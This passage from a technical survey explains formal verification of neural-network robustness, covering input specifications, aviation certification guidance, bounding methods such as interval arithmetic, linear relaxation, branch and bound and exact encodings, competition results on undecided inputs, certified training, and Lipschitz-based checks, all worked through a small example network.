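A user would like to prove robustness for real images only, but there is generally no formal description of the meaningful inputs (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024, *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*). Some competition benchmarks use a second neural network in place of such a description. In one, a generator produces pictures of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the vehicle's distance and four for the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the network under test as a single network with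 five inputs, and the specification sets a range for each input. The proof then covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so its value depends on how closely they resemble real camera images.

A proof can realistically cover the whole input space when a network has few inputs. With five inputs, for example, dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes that together cover the space. One competition benchmark, on safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables, requires a proof over the entire bounded state space. Cofer therefore recommends that aviation start with networks that take a few well-defined sensor values rather than images.

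### From proved inputs to future inputs

The balls cover almost no future images, but they can support an estimate about those images. Ladner and colleagues report results for CNN-7, a CIFAR-10 network tested with α,β-CROWN at radius 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 66.04%, or 6,604 of 10,000 test images.

For those 6,604 balls, robustness is proved. The share of future images for which the verifier would also return a proof is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of

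0.6604 ± 1.96 × √(0.6604 × 0.3396 / 10,000)

or about 65.1% to 67.0%. With only 100 test images, the same percentage would give an interval of roughly 57% to 75%. Even if a verifier certified all 100, the data would still be compatible with failure on about 3% of future images.

The interval is valid only if future images are drawn at random from the same source as the test images. A new camera or a change of season can violate this condition, as can an attacker, who can choose to start from an image that the verifier cannot certify. The estimate also depends on the verifier's time limit. For CNN-7, verification reached the 1,000-second limit on 658 images, so the share of test images that are correctly classified and truly robust could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%, a wider range than the sampling error.

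The estimate also doesn't certify any particular new image. A user who needs a guarantee for that image has to run the verifier on it, which may take a long time.

Percentages from competition benchmarks can't be used to estimate how many ordinary photographs a network handles robustly, because the proposers choose the cases for difficulty. For the benchmark with radius 1/255, they removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a simple verifier could already certify, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. If a tool proves 90% of those cases, the figure measures how well the tool handles difficult images.

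### Choosing the radius

A smaller radius makes proofs easier but covers fewer of the changes that can happen. The MetaRoom benchmark includes camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. These are useful for testing verifiers, but a camera on a moving robot will shake by much more.

A larger radius includes more of the realistic changes but makes more inputs borderline. In the small network's square, raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles the share of inputs that fail, from 6.75% to 13.5%. In real networks that share can grow faster, as it did for one of the digit classifiers in the previous section.

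Developers can train a network for the larger radius, but this lowers its ordinary accuracy. The CNN-7 network trained for radius 2/255 classifies 83.54% of unaltered test images correctly. The one trained for 8/255 classifies 57.19% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

Ideally, the radius comes from the application, such as the known error of a sensor. It can also be tuned to the network, as in the power-grid benchmark, where the size of the change was adjusted by checking whether PGD could easily find a counterexample. That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs cases that are neither trivial nor hopeless, but in a safety claim it would mean that the developer had picked a requirement the network already seemed to meet. Anyone judging a safety claim should ask where the radius came from and whether the developer chose it before seeing the results.

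### Aviation and the ISO/IEC standard

Aviation regulators ask for evidence about a whole operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. They use some terms differently from verification researchers. According to Cofer, generalization concerns new inputs inside the domain that lie between training points, stability concerns small disturbances around training points, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the domain. Stability in this sense is close to what verification researchers call local robustness. When an aviation document describes a network as robust near the boundary, it may therefore mean the edge of the operational domain rather than the network's decision boundary.

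The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace studied how proofs could support certification in a joint project, ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, for maintenance on the ground. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives, but the tools need to handle larger networks.

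Collins also submitted three bearing-life networks to the verification competition, with three types of property:

- Robustness: between 2 and 16 input values change by 5% to 40% around a test point.
- Monotonicity: inputs shift steadily by 5% to 20% from a test point, and the property restricts the direction in which values may move.
- If-then: whenever the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimated life lies in an expected range.

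The networks take 400 to 800 input values, so a proof for 16 altered values does not cover a sensor fault that affects hundreds of them.

Engineers start with global requirements, and checking properties at test points is only a substitute. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced global stability and monotonicity with local properties at the points of the test dataset so that existing verifiers could handle them. They did not calculate how far the local results can differ from the global requirement, leaving that to future work. Until someone does, extending the results from the test points to the whole domain depends on how representative the test set is.

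ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), international standard 24029-2, sets out a general method for using formal methods on neural networks. According to the standard, local guarantees do not extend to other samples, and statistical evidence can demonstrate robustness while formal analysis can prove it. A stability criterion must hold throughout a stated domain, not just on a dataset, and must specify the domain, the possible outputs and the expected property. The standard allows assessors to check whether the output's variation stays below a threshold or to find the size of the largest stable domain. They must use the same task, domain and objective to compare two networks, so they cannot compare one network's certified accuracy at radius 2/255 with another's at 8/255.

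EASA carried the ForMuLA results into MLEAP, a larger research project on approving machine learning. EASA lists the project's test cases as speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance and visual inspection for maintenance. The final report covers representative data, guarantees of generalization and model robustness, and EASA is using it to help write rules for AI in aviation. The industry's own certification standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development when Kirov described it in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, written for a 2026 conference keynote.

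## Proving robustness and sorting out the undecided inputs

Once a user has fixed the input set, the verifier must determine whether the smallest margin over that set is positive. Computing the exact minimum can take a very long time, so most tools first compute a quick lower bound and do more work only if that bound is negative. Albarghouthi separates abstraction-based methods, which run a whole set of inputs through the network approximately, from constraint-based methods, which turn the network into equations and inequalities and solve them. The leading tools combine both kinds of method.

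The small network from the first section is enough to show what each method can prove:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

m = h1 − h2 − 0.2

At (0.3, 0.25) the answer is A, and the decision boundary is 0.15 away in the L-infinity norm. A perfect verifier would prove robustness at every radius below 0.15 and find a counterexample at every larger one.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method replaces every number in the network with a range. At radius 0.05 it works like this:

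1. x1 lies between 0.25 and 0.35, and x2 between 0.20 and 0.30.
2. x1 + x2 therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.65. The smallest x1 minus the largest x2 is −0.05 and the largest x1 minus the smallest x2 is 0.15, so x1 − x2 lies between those values.
3. After the ReLUs, h1 lies between 0.45 and 0.65, and h2 between 0 and 0.15.
4. m is at least 0.45 − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.10.

The bound is positive, so the network is robust in this ball. At radius 0.10, the same steps give h1 ≥ 0.35 and h2 ≤ 0.25, so m is at least −0.10 and the verdict is undecided. The true smallest margin is +0.10. The bound is too low because h1 is smallest at (0.2, 0.15) while h2 is largest at (0.4, 0.15). No single input produces both values, but interval arithmetic treats the two ranges as independent.

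This loss occurs even where the network is linear. In the ball of radius 0.009 around the borderline input (0.3, 0.11), both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged. The smallest margin there is 0.002, but interval bounds give −0.016.

### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps a formula for each number instead of only its range. Weighted sums of linear formulas are linear, so only the ReLUs need approximating, and often only some of them. Let l and u be the lower and upper limits on the number z that enters a ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU always passes z through, and if u is at most 0, it always returns 0. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* calls such a ReLU stable. An unstable ReLU can do either, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

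α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the term "relaxation error" for the area between the lines and the graph.

Here is the calculation at radius 0.10, where intervals failed:

1. x1 + x2 lies between 0.35 and 0.75, so the first ReLU is stable and h1 = x1 + x2.
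2. x1 − x2 lies between −0.15 and 0.25, so the second ReLU is unstable. Its upper line is h2 ≤ 0.625·(x1 − x2 + 0.15).
3. Substituting both into m gives m ≥ 0.375·x1 + 1.625·x2 − 0.29375.
4. Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.15, where it equals 0.025.

The bound is positive, so the property is proved. In step 3, part of x1 cancelled out, which cannot happen when the method keeps only ranges.

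In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU with one of its lines, rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. It must first have l and u for every ReLU, which it gets by running the same procedure on each layer, from the first onward. A loose range in an early layer therefore widens the ranges after it and can make more ReLUs unstable.

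In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show that many published verifiers are variants of this method. Fast-Lin and DeepZ give the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the lower slope separately, which can give tighter bounds. The later α-CROWN adjusts each α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so stopping the optimisation early can weaken the bound but can't make it false.

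In the example, α does not affect the lower limit on m, because h2 enters m with a minus sign and so only its upper line is used. α would affect an upper limit on m, which is needed to prove answer B. At radius 0.10, the upper limit is 0.55 with α = 0 and 0.50, the exact maximum, with α = 1.

At radius 0.12, the relaxation gives m ≥ −0.035. The true minimum is 0.06, so this robust input is undecided.

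### Branch and bound

A verifier can often settle such a case by splitting it into easier ones. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the verifier can either cut the input set into smaller sets or fix the sign of the number entering an unstable ReLU. It then computes a bound for each part. The property holds if every part has a positive bound and fails if any part contains a counterexample. Parts with neither result need further splitting.

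At radius 0.12, the only unstable ReLU is the second, because x1 − x2 lies between −0.19 and 0.29. Splitting on its sign gives two linear cases:

- If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then h2 = x1 − x2 and m = 2·x2 − 0.2. Since x2 is at least 0.13, m is at least 0.06.
- If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and m = x1 + x2 − 0.2. Since x1 + x2 is at least 0.31, m is at least 0.11.

Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust at radius 0.12.

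The value 0.11 is lower than it needs to be. It comes from the corner (0.18, 0.13), where x1 is larger than x2, so that point isn't in the second case. An extension called β-CROWN uses the condition that defines the case by adding β·(x1 − x2) to the formula for m, with β at least 0. In this case x1 − x2 is never positive, so the new formula is never larger than m and its minimum is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the formula becomes 2·x1 − 0.2, which is at least 0.16, the exact minimum. β-CROWN optimises β together with α.

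At radius 0.16, x2 can fall to 0.09, and the first case gives a minimum of −0.02. The formula is exact there, so a real input produces this negative value. One such input is (0.3, 0.09), the counterexample that FGSM also found.

An image classifier can have thousands of unstable ReLUs, and the cases a verifier must consider form a tree. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how a verifier fixes one more ReLU as active or inactive at each level and recomputes the bounds at each node. Twenty levels can produce more than a million cases. Fixing a ReLU removes its relaxation error and usually tightens the ranges of later ReLUs, so the choice of which ReLU to split first matters a great deal.

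NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, avoids repeated work with a technique from logic solvers. It records combinations of ReLU states that it has ruled out and skips them elsewhere in the tree. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added a method that clips away parts of the input region that cannot contain a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include the team's report that this could cut problem size and running time by more than half on networks used to prove that a control system is stable.

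### Exact encodings

Instead of approximating the ReLUs, a verifier can describe them exactly and pass the whole problem to a general solver. Mixed-integer programming allows linear constraints together with variables that must be whole numbers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* gives each unstable ReLU, with input z and output h, a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

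h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. If a is 0, the first and third force h = 0.

At radius 0.12, the solver minimizes m under these constraints. Such solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the exact description back into the linear relaxation. The minimum is again −0.035, at the point (0.18, 0.13) with a = 0.5 and h2 = 0.145. In the real network, h2 is 0.05 at that point, so the point is not a counterexample. The solver then tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, finds minima of 0.16 and 0.06, and returns the smaller, 0.06, as the exact minimum.

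Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a search over true-or-false choices with an arithmetic solver. An SMT verifier looks directly for an input in the ball with m ≤ 0. Reluplex, the SMT-based verifier described in the first section, stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to be wrong for that input. At radius 0.12, it could start from (0.18, 0.13) with h2 = 0.11. This satisfies every linear condition, including m ≤ 0, but the correct h2 is 0.05. Correcting h2 raises m to 0.06, and so does moving x1 to 0.24 to make x1 − x2 equal 0.11. After enough failed repairs, Reluplex splits on the ReLU, finds a contradiction in both cases and returns "unsat". In experiments, Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs.

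The 2017 mixed-integer verifier found the smallest adversarial changes 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, and it handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier at an L-infinity radius of 0.1, it gave a definite answer for every test image, finding counterexamples for 4.38% and proving robustness for the rest. No one had computed an exact figure of this kind for an MNIST classifier before.

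Most of that speed came from good bounds. The tool computed quick interval bounds first and solved slower linear programs only for ReLUs that the intervals left unstable. On a digit classifier trained to be easy to verify, a query took 3.5 seconds on average, and the solver explored about two cases. When the developers computed the ranges for all valid images instead of only those in the ball, the averages rose to 58 seconds and 650 cases. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks and computes the ranges with α-CROWN.

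### Why borderline inputs stay undecided

The table compares the lower bounds on m at (0.3, 0.25).

| Radius | True minimum | Intervals | Linear relaxation | After one split | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.20 | proved |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.025 | 0.10 | proved |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.18 | −0.035 | 0.06 | proved |
| 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.34 | −0.155 | −0.02 | violated |

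A verifier's proof fails once the error in its bound exceeds the true minimum. As the radius grows from 0.05 to 0.12, the true minimum shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06, while the error of the linear relaxation grows from 0.025 to 0.095. For this input, intervals can prove robustness for radii up to 0.075 and the relaxation up to about 0.108, although the boundary is 0.15 away.

The same thing happens when the radius stays fixed and the input changes. At radius 0.12, the input (0.3, 0.3) has a smallest margin of 0.16, because it is 0.2 from the boundary. The relaxation error is 0.12, larger than at (0.3, 0.25), but the bound is still positive, at 0.04, so the proof succeeds. The undecided inputs are therefore mostly borderline rather than a random sample of all inputs, and they include both robust inputs and inputs with a counterexample that no attack has found.

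Whether a verifier can decide an input can depend on how the network computes its function, as well as on the input's distance from the boundary. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. Every input keeps its class and its distance to the boundary, but the property becomes harder to prove.

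### The convex relaxation barrier

No better choice of lines would have proved the case at radius 0.12, because the bound of −0.035 already uses the best line available. The triangle formed by the upper line and the ReLU is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph, given only the range of z.

The error comes from considering the ReLU by itself. The relaxation allowed h2 = 0.145 at an input difference of 0.05, which is the average of two real points. At (0.18, 0.37), the difference is −0.19 and h2 is 0. At (0.42, 0.13), the difference and h2 are both 0.29. Both inputs have x1 + x2 = 0.55, but the relaxation combined their average h2 with the sum of 0.31 from a third corner of the ball, (0.18, 0.13).

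Salman and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately, including those that solve the equivalent dual problem. None can do better than the optimal relaxation of this kind. To see how much looser the faster methods' bounds were, they computed the optimum on a cluster with 1,000 processor nodes, using more than 22 processor-years. The table gives the resulting bounds on robust error for three networks with 200 ReLUs each. Robust error is the share of MNIST test images that are misclassified or have a counterexample.

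| Training, radius | PGD attack: at least | Exact search: between | Optimal relaxation: at most | Fast relaxation: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% and 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Normal, 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37% and 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| For easy verification, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% exactly | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the adversarially trained network, the optimal relaxation could not rule out failure on 61.59% of the images. A mixed-integer solver proved that some of these images, at least 27% of the full set, were robust. Better bounding lines alone would have improved on the fast method by only about 10 percentage points.

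The exact search also performed poorly on the normally trained network, leaving about 41% of the images undecided even with an hour per problem. This network is far smaller than the one on which the 2017 verifier decided every image. The last row shows how much training matters, since the same architecture had no undecided images when it was trained with verification in mind.

### Tighter relaxations

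One way past the barrier is to constrain several ReLUs together. Computing joint constraints for all the ReLUs is slow, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes doing it only for a small subset. It selects this subset with the rules that branch and bound uses to choose where to split, since those rules already pick out ReLUs with poor bounds.

Another way is to track products of variables. A ReLU with input z and output h satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0 exactly. Linear constraints can't express the product, but semidefinite programming can approximate it by adding a variable for each product and constraining all these variables jointly. This takes more computation, which limits the size of the networks it can handle. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put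 the practical limit of such methods at about 10,000 neurons, whereas linear methods scale to millions.

Chiu and colleagues combined the two approaches for the L2 norm, where linear methods do badly. α-CROWN works with a separate range for each neuron, which amounts to drawing a box around a round set. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 32 times as far for a layer of 1,000 neurons. The new method keeps more of the set's shape and replaces the semidefinite condition with a stricter one that is quicker to check.

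On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an L2 radius of 32/255, α-CROWN proved 0.5% of the images robust, and β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 12.5%. The new method proved 39.5% without branch and bound and 49% with it, and both versions were faster than β-CROWN. PGD attacks showed that at most 63.5% of the images could be robust, which leaves 14.5% undecided. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the gap between the share proved robust and the upper bound from attacks was two percentage points.

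Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, also required every product to be non-negative. On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden ReLUs, their bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. To save time, they solve a reformulated problem, but an optimiser can stop at a suboptimal solution to it, whose value may not be a valid bound. They therefore need a second calculation to certify the solution, and so far it is as large as the semidefinite problem they set out to avoid. Whether the relaxation stays this tight on larger, trained networks is an open question.

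### The worst case, and the sizes that verifiers handle

No relaxation is likely to remove the need for search altogether, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates the difficulty using 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula such as "(p or q or not r) and (…)". Nobody knows an algorithm that solves 3-SAT quickly for every formula.

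A small ReLU network can represent any such formula. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause "p or q or not r" can become ReLU(r − p − q), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Further ReLUs reject inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The network then has an input with a specified output exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution.

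The result concerns the hardest networks of each size, and size poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. Ladner and colleagues list competition networks ranging from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their proposers used fewer layers and replaced a standard component to make verification feasible.

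The competition results also show roughly how much search adds. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry, runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN, the best tool, found 1,182 and 1,982. The simple attack found nearly as many counterexamples as the best tool, but a single relaxation produced only about a quarter as many proofs. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of search, because SuperSimple took part in fewer benchmarks and several benchmark proposers had removed cases that CROWN could already prove.

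### How many inputs remain undecided

The best evidence on undecided inputs comes from the competition's "Challenging Certified Training" benchmark. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, trained six image classifiers with recent methods for certified robustness and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The true robust accuracy must lie between the certified accuracy and the certified accuracy plus the percentage of images that timed out. The fifth column shows this range.

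| Network | Dataset, L-infinity radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Possible robust accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 66.04–72.62% | 658 (6.58%) |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 60.28–74.61% | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 35.49–36.83% | 134 (1.34%) |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 34.60–35.92% | 132 (1.32%) |
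| CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 27.81–30.17% | 236 (2.36%) |
| Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 28.35–32.36% | 401 (4.01%) |

Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out without a verdict. Running those tasks one after another would take about 35 days.

There are enough timeouts to affect comparisons between networks. At radius 2/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than that of its wide version. But their ranges overlap, so the wide network could be more robust, with a larger share of images that are robust but hard to prove. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so these results don't establish which network is more robust in any of the three pairs.

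Verification times out far less often at radius 8/255, even though the balls are larger. The networks at this radius are different ones, trained for it, so the lower rate doesn't mean that a larger radius makes a given network easier to verify.

### Counting and reporting undecided inputs

A report should give both certified accuracy, which counts undecided inputs as failures, and robust accuracy under attack, which counts them as successes. Either figure alone does not show how many inputs are undecided.

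Undecided inputs can't legitimately be left out of the total, because they are more often borderline than the others. For the wide network at 2/255, dropping the 1,433 timeouts would raise the apparent certified accuracy from 60.28% (6,028 of 10,000) to 70.4% (6,028 of 8,567).

A clear report puts every test input into one of four groups. If all the timeouts were on correctly classified images, the figures for the wide network are:

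- misclassified without any change: 1,463;
- correctly classified, with a counterexample: 1,076;
- correctly classified and proved robust: 6,028;
- correctly classified but undecided: 1,433.

The network's undecided images outnumber those with a known counterexample and make up about a sixth of the images it classifies correctly, but its certified accuracy does not show either fact.

The report should also state the norm, the radius, the verifier and its version, the time limit and the hardware, because changing any of them can move inputs between the last three groups. It also helps to give the reason for each undecided verdict, because the competition scores a timeout, a crash and an "unknown" alike, but they have different remedies. A timeout may need more time and a crash may need more memory, but if an incomplete verifier returned "unknown" before the time limit, a longer limit won't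 change the result.

If an input is undecided, a tighter relaxation, a longer search or a second verifier may prove it robust, and a proof from any sound tool is enough. A stronger attack may instead find an adversarial example. An input that remains undecided can often be certified at a smaller radius. For example, linear relaxation alone could not certify (0.3, 0.25) at radius 0.12, but it could at 0.10. The report should then give 0.10 as the proved radius for that input and still list it as undecided at 0.12.

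## Training for wider margins and declining to answer near the boundary

A verifier tends to leave an input undecided when the input is close to the decision boundary or when the verifier's bounds around it are loose. Certified training can reduce both causes by moving the boundary away from the training examples and shaping the weights so that quickly computed bounds become tight. Some inputs will still lie near a boundary. A deployed system can decline to answer those if it has a check fast enough to run on every input as it arrives.

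### Training on interval bounds

Ordinary training lowers a loss, usually cross-entropy, computed from the class scores at each training example. With two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. This loss is large when m is negative and approaches zero as m grows.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, added a second loss based on the interval bounds from the previous section. For each training example, the method works like this:

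1. Pass the whole ball of radius ε through the network with interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper limit for every class score.
2. Build a list of worst-case scores from the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of these worst-case scores.

The total loss is

κ · loss(actual scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores)

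where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. If the correct class still wins with the worst-case scores, the network is provably robust in that ball. The bounds cost about as much as two ordinary passes through the network, so a developer can compute them at every training step. Gowal and colleagues found that they had to start with ε at zero and raise it slowly. They also started κ at 1, which is ordinary training, and reduced it to 1/2.

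The small network from the first section shows why this loss pushes the boundary away from the data. Its margin for class A is m = h1 − h2 − 0.2. For the training example (0.3, 0.11), whose correct class is A, m is 0.02 and the ordinary loss is 0.68. At radius 0.05, the lower interval bound on m is −0.18, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.79. Training can lower both losses by raising the constant −0.2, which moves the boundary down and away from the example.

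The interval bound becomes positive only when the constant rises above −0.02. With a constant of −0.01, the nearby boundary is the line x2 = 0.005, which is 0.105 from the example, although any distance above 0.05 would make the example robust. If (0.3, 0.04) belongs to class B, the network now misclassifies it. A boundary at x2 = 0.045 would have made the example robust and kept (0.3, 0.04) correctly classified. Training with loose bounds therefore pushes the boundary further than necessary, which reduces ordinary accuracy.

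Training can also change the other weights to tighten the interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt until these bounds, which are loose for most networks, become tight. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, found that the resulting networks also have sparser activations, with fewer active ReLUs.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Adversarial training, introduced in the second section, uses the loss at the worst point that an attack such as PGD can find. The true worst-case loss is at least this large and at most the loss computed from interval bounds.

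De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed several ways of mixing the two. The simplest is MTL-IBP:

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · bound loss

In the original small network, the best attack on the example (0.3, 0.11) at radius 0.05 reaches (0.3, 0.06), where the margin is −0.08 and the loss is 0.73. The bound loss is 0.79, so with α = 0.5 the mixture is 0.76. Training with α close to 0 produces networks that are hard to verify even with complete verifiers, while α close to 1 produces networks that are easy to verify but less accurate on unaltered inputs.

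The mixture may be lower than the true worst-case loss, but this can't produce a false certificate, because the developer still runs a sound verifier on the finished network. De Palma and colleagues found that the mixtures closest to the true worst-case loss did not necessarily give the best networks.

Tighter bounds do not help either. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that training with linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with intervals. They cite earlier research that attributes this to the optimisation, because tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to lower step by step.

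Newer methods vary the same mixture. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around the point an attack found. CC-DIST (from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, 2026) and AD-CERT (from Melis and colleagues) first train a "teacher" network on attacks, then train a second network to imitate it while lowering the bound loss.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

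Melis and colleagues compared these methods on networks with the same seven-layer design. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images, then the certified accuracy. The radii are in the L-infinity norm. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
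| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

The CNN-7 network for radius 2/255 in the previous section's table of timeouts does better than every row here on both figures.

The AD-CERT network is easier to verify than its attack-trained teacher but less accurate. At radius 2/255, the teacher classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% under AutoAttack, but a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images it tried. The AD-CERT network's accuracy was 9.46 percentage points lower on unaltered images and 4.02 points lower under attack. The verifier proved 65.08% of its answers correct and robust, only about three points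 below its accuracy under attack.

At a radius of 8/255, ordinary accuracy fell by 19.86 points, and the certified network misclassified 46% of unaltered images, which few applications could accept. On handwritten digits, ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.43% to 98.85% at the much larger radius of 0.3, and certified accuracy was 93.98%.

Progress at the larger CIFAR-10 radius, 8/255, has been slow. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 67.96%, or a certified accuracy of 32.04%. The best figure in the table is less than four points higher. SortNet, a network designed to limit how fast its scores can change, does better, at 40.39%, but it does much worse than AD-CERT at 2/255.

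Some of the apparent progress came from unequal tuning. *CTBENCH* found that the advantage of recent methods shrank considerably once the older ones were also well tuned. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared each method's whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, using 300 training runs per method on each benchmark. An older method, CROWN-IBP, gained nearly six points of ordinary accuracy over its best published result. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the methods differed little.

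The published accuracy figures may also be too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings by looking at results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main comparison to keep their figures comparable. When they instead chose the settings on held-out training images, every method had worse test results. The older rows in the table come mostly from *CTBENCH*, which they name as an example of tuning on test data, so a developer should expect somewhat lower accuracy on new images.

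Their timing results are more encouraging for comparing networks. On CIFAR-10, cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the trade-off curves unchanged. For the SABR networks at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,585 hours to 227.

Certified training also works for networks that control machines. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues passed whole sets of altered inputs through a control network during training and penalised large sets of outputs. Verifiers could then verify the resulting networks for input changes up to nine times larger than with standard training.

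### The Lipschitz check

Even after certified training, a complete verifier can take minutes on one image, which is too slow for a camera that delivers many images per second. A much faster check uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly a function can change. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin m if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

An input change of size ε can therefore lower the margin by at most L·ε. If the margin at x is larger than that, it stays positive throughout the ball, so the system can certify x whenever

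margin at x > L · ε

With several classes, the system checks the predicted class against each rival. The network has already computed the scores, so once L is known, the check needs only a subtraction and a comparison per rival. According to Murray, it takes milliseconds per input.

Finding L is harder. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) derive a safe value layer by layer. Multiplying two inputs by a weight matrix increases the difference between them by at most the norm of the matrix, and a ReLU never increases it. The product of the norms of all layers except the last therefore limits how much a change can grow before the last layer. Each class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's inputs, so the last factor in L is the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

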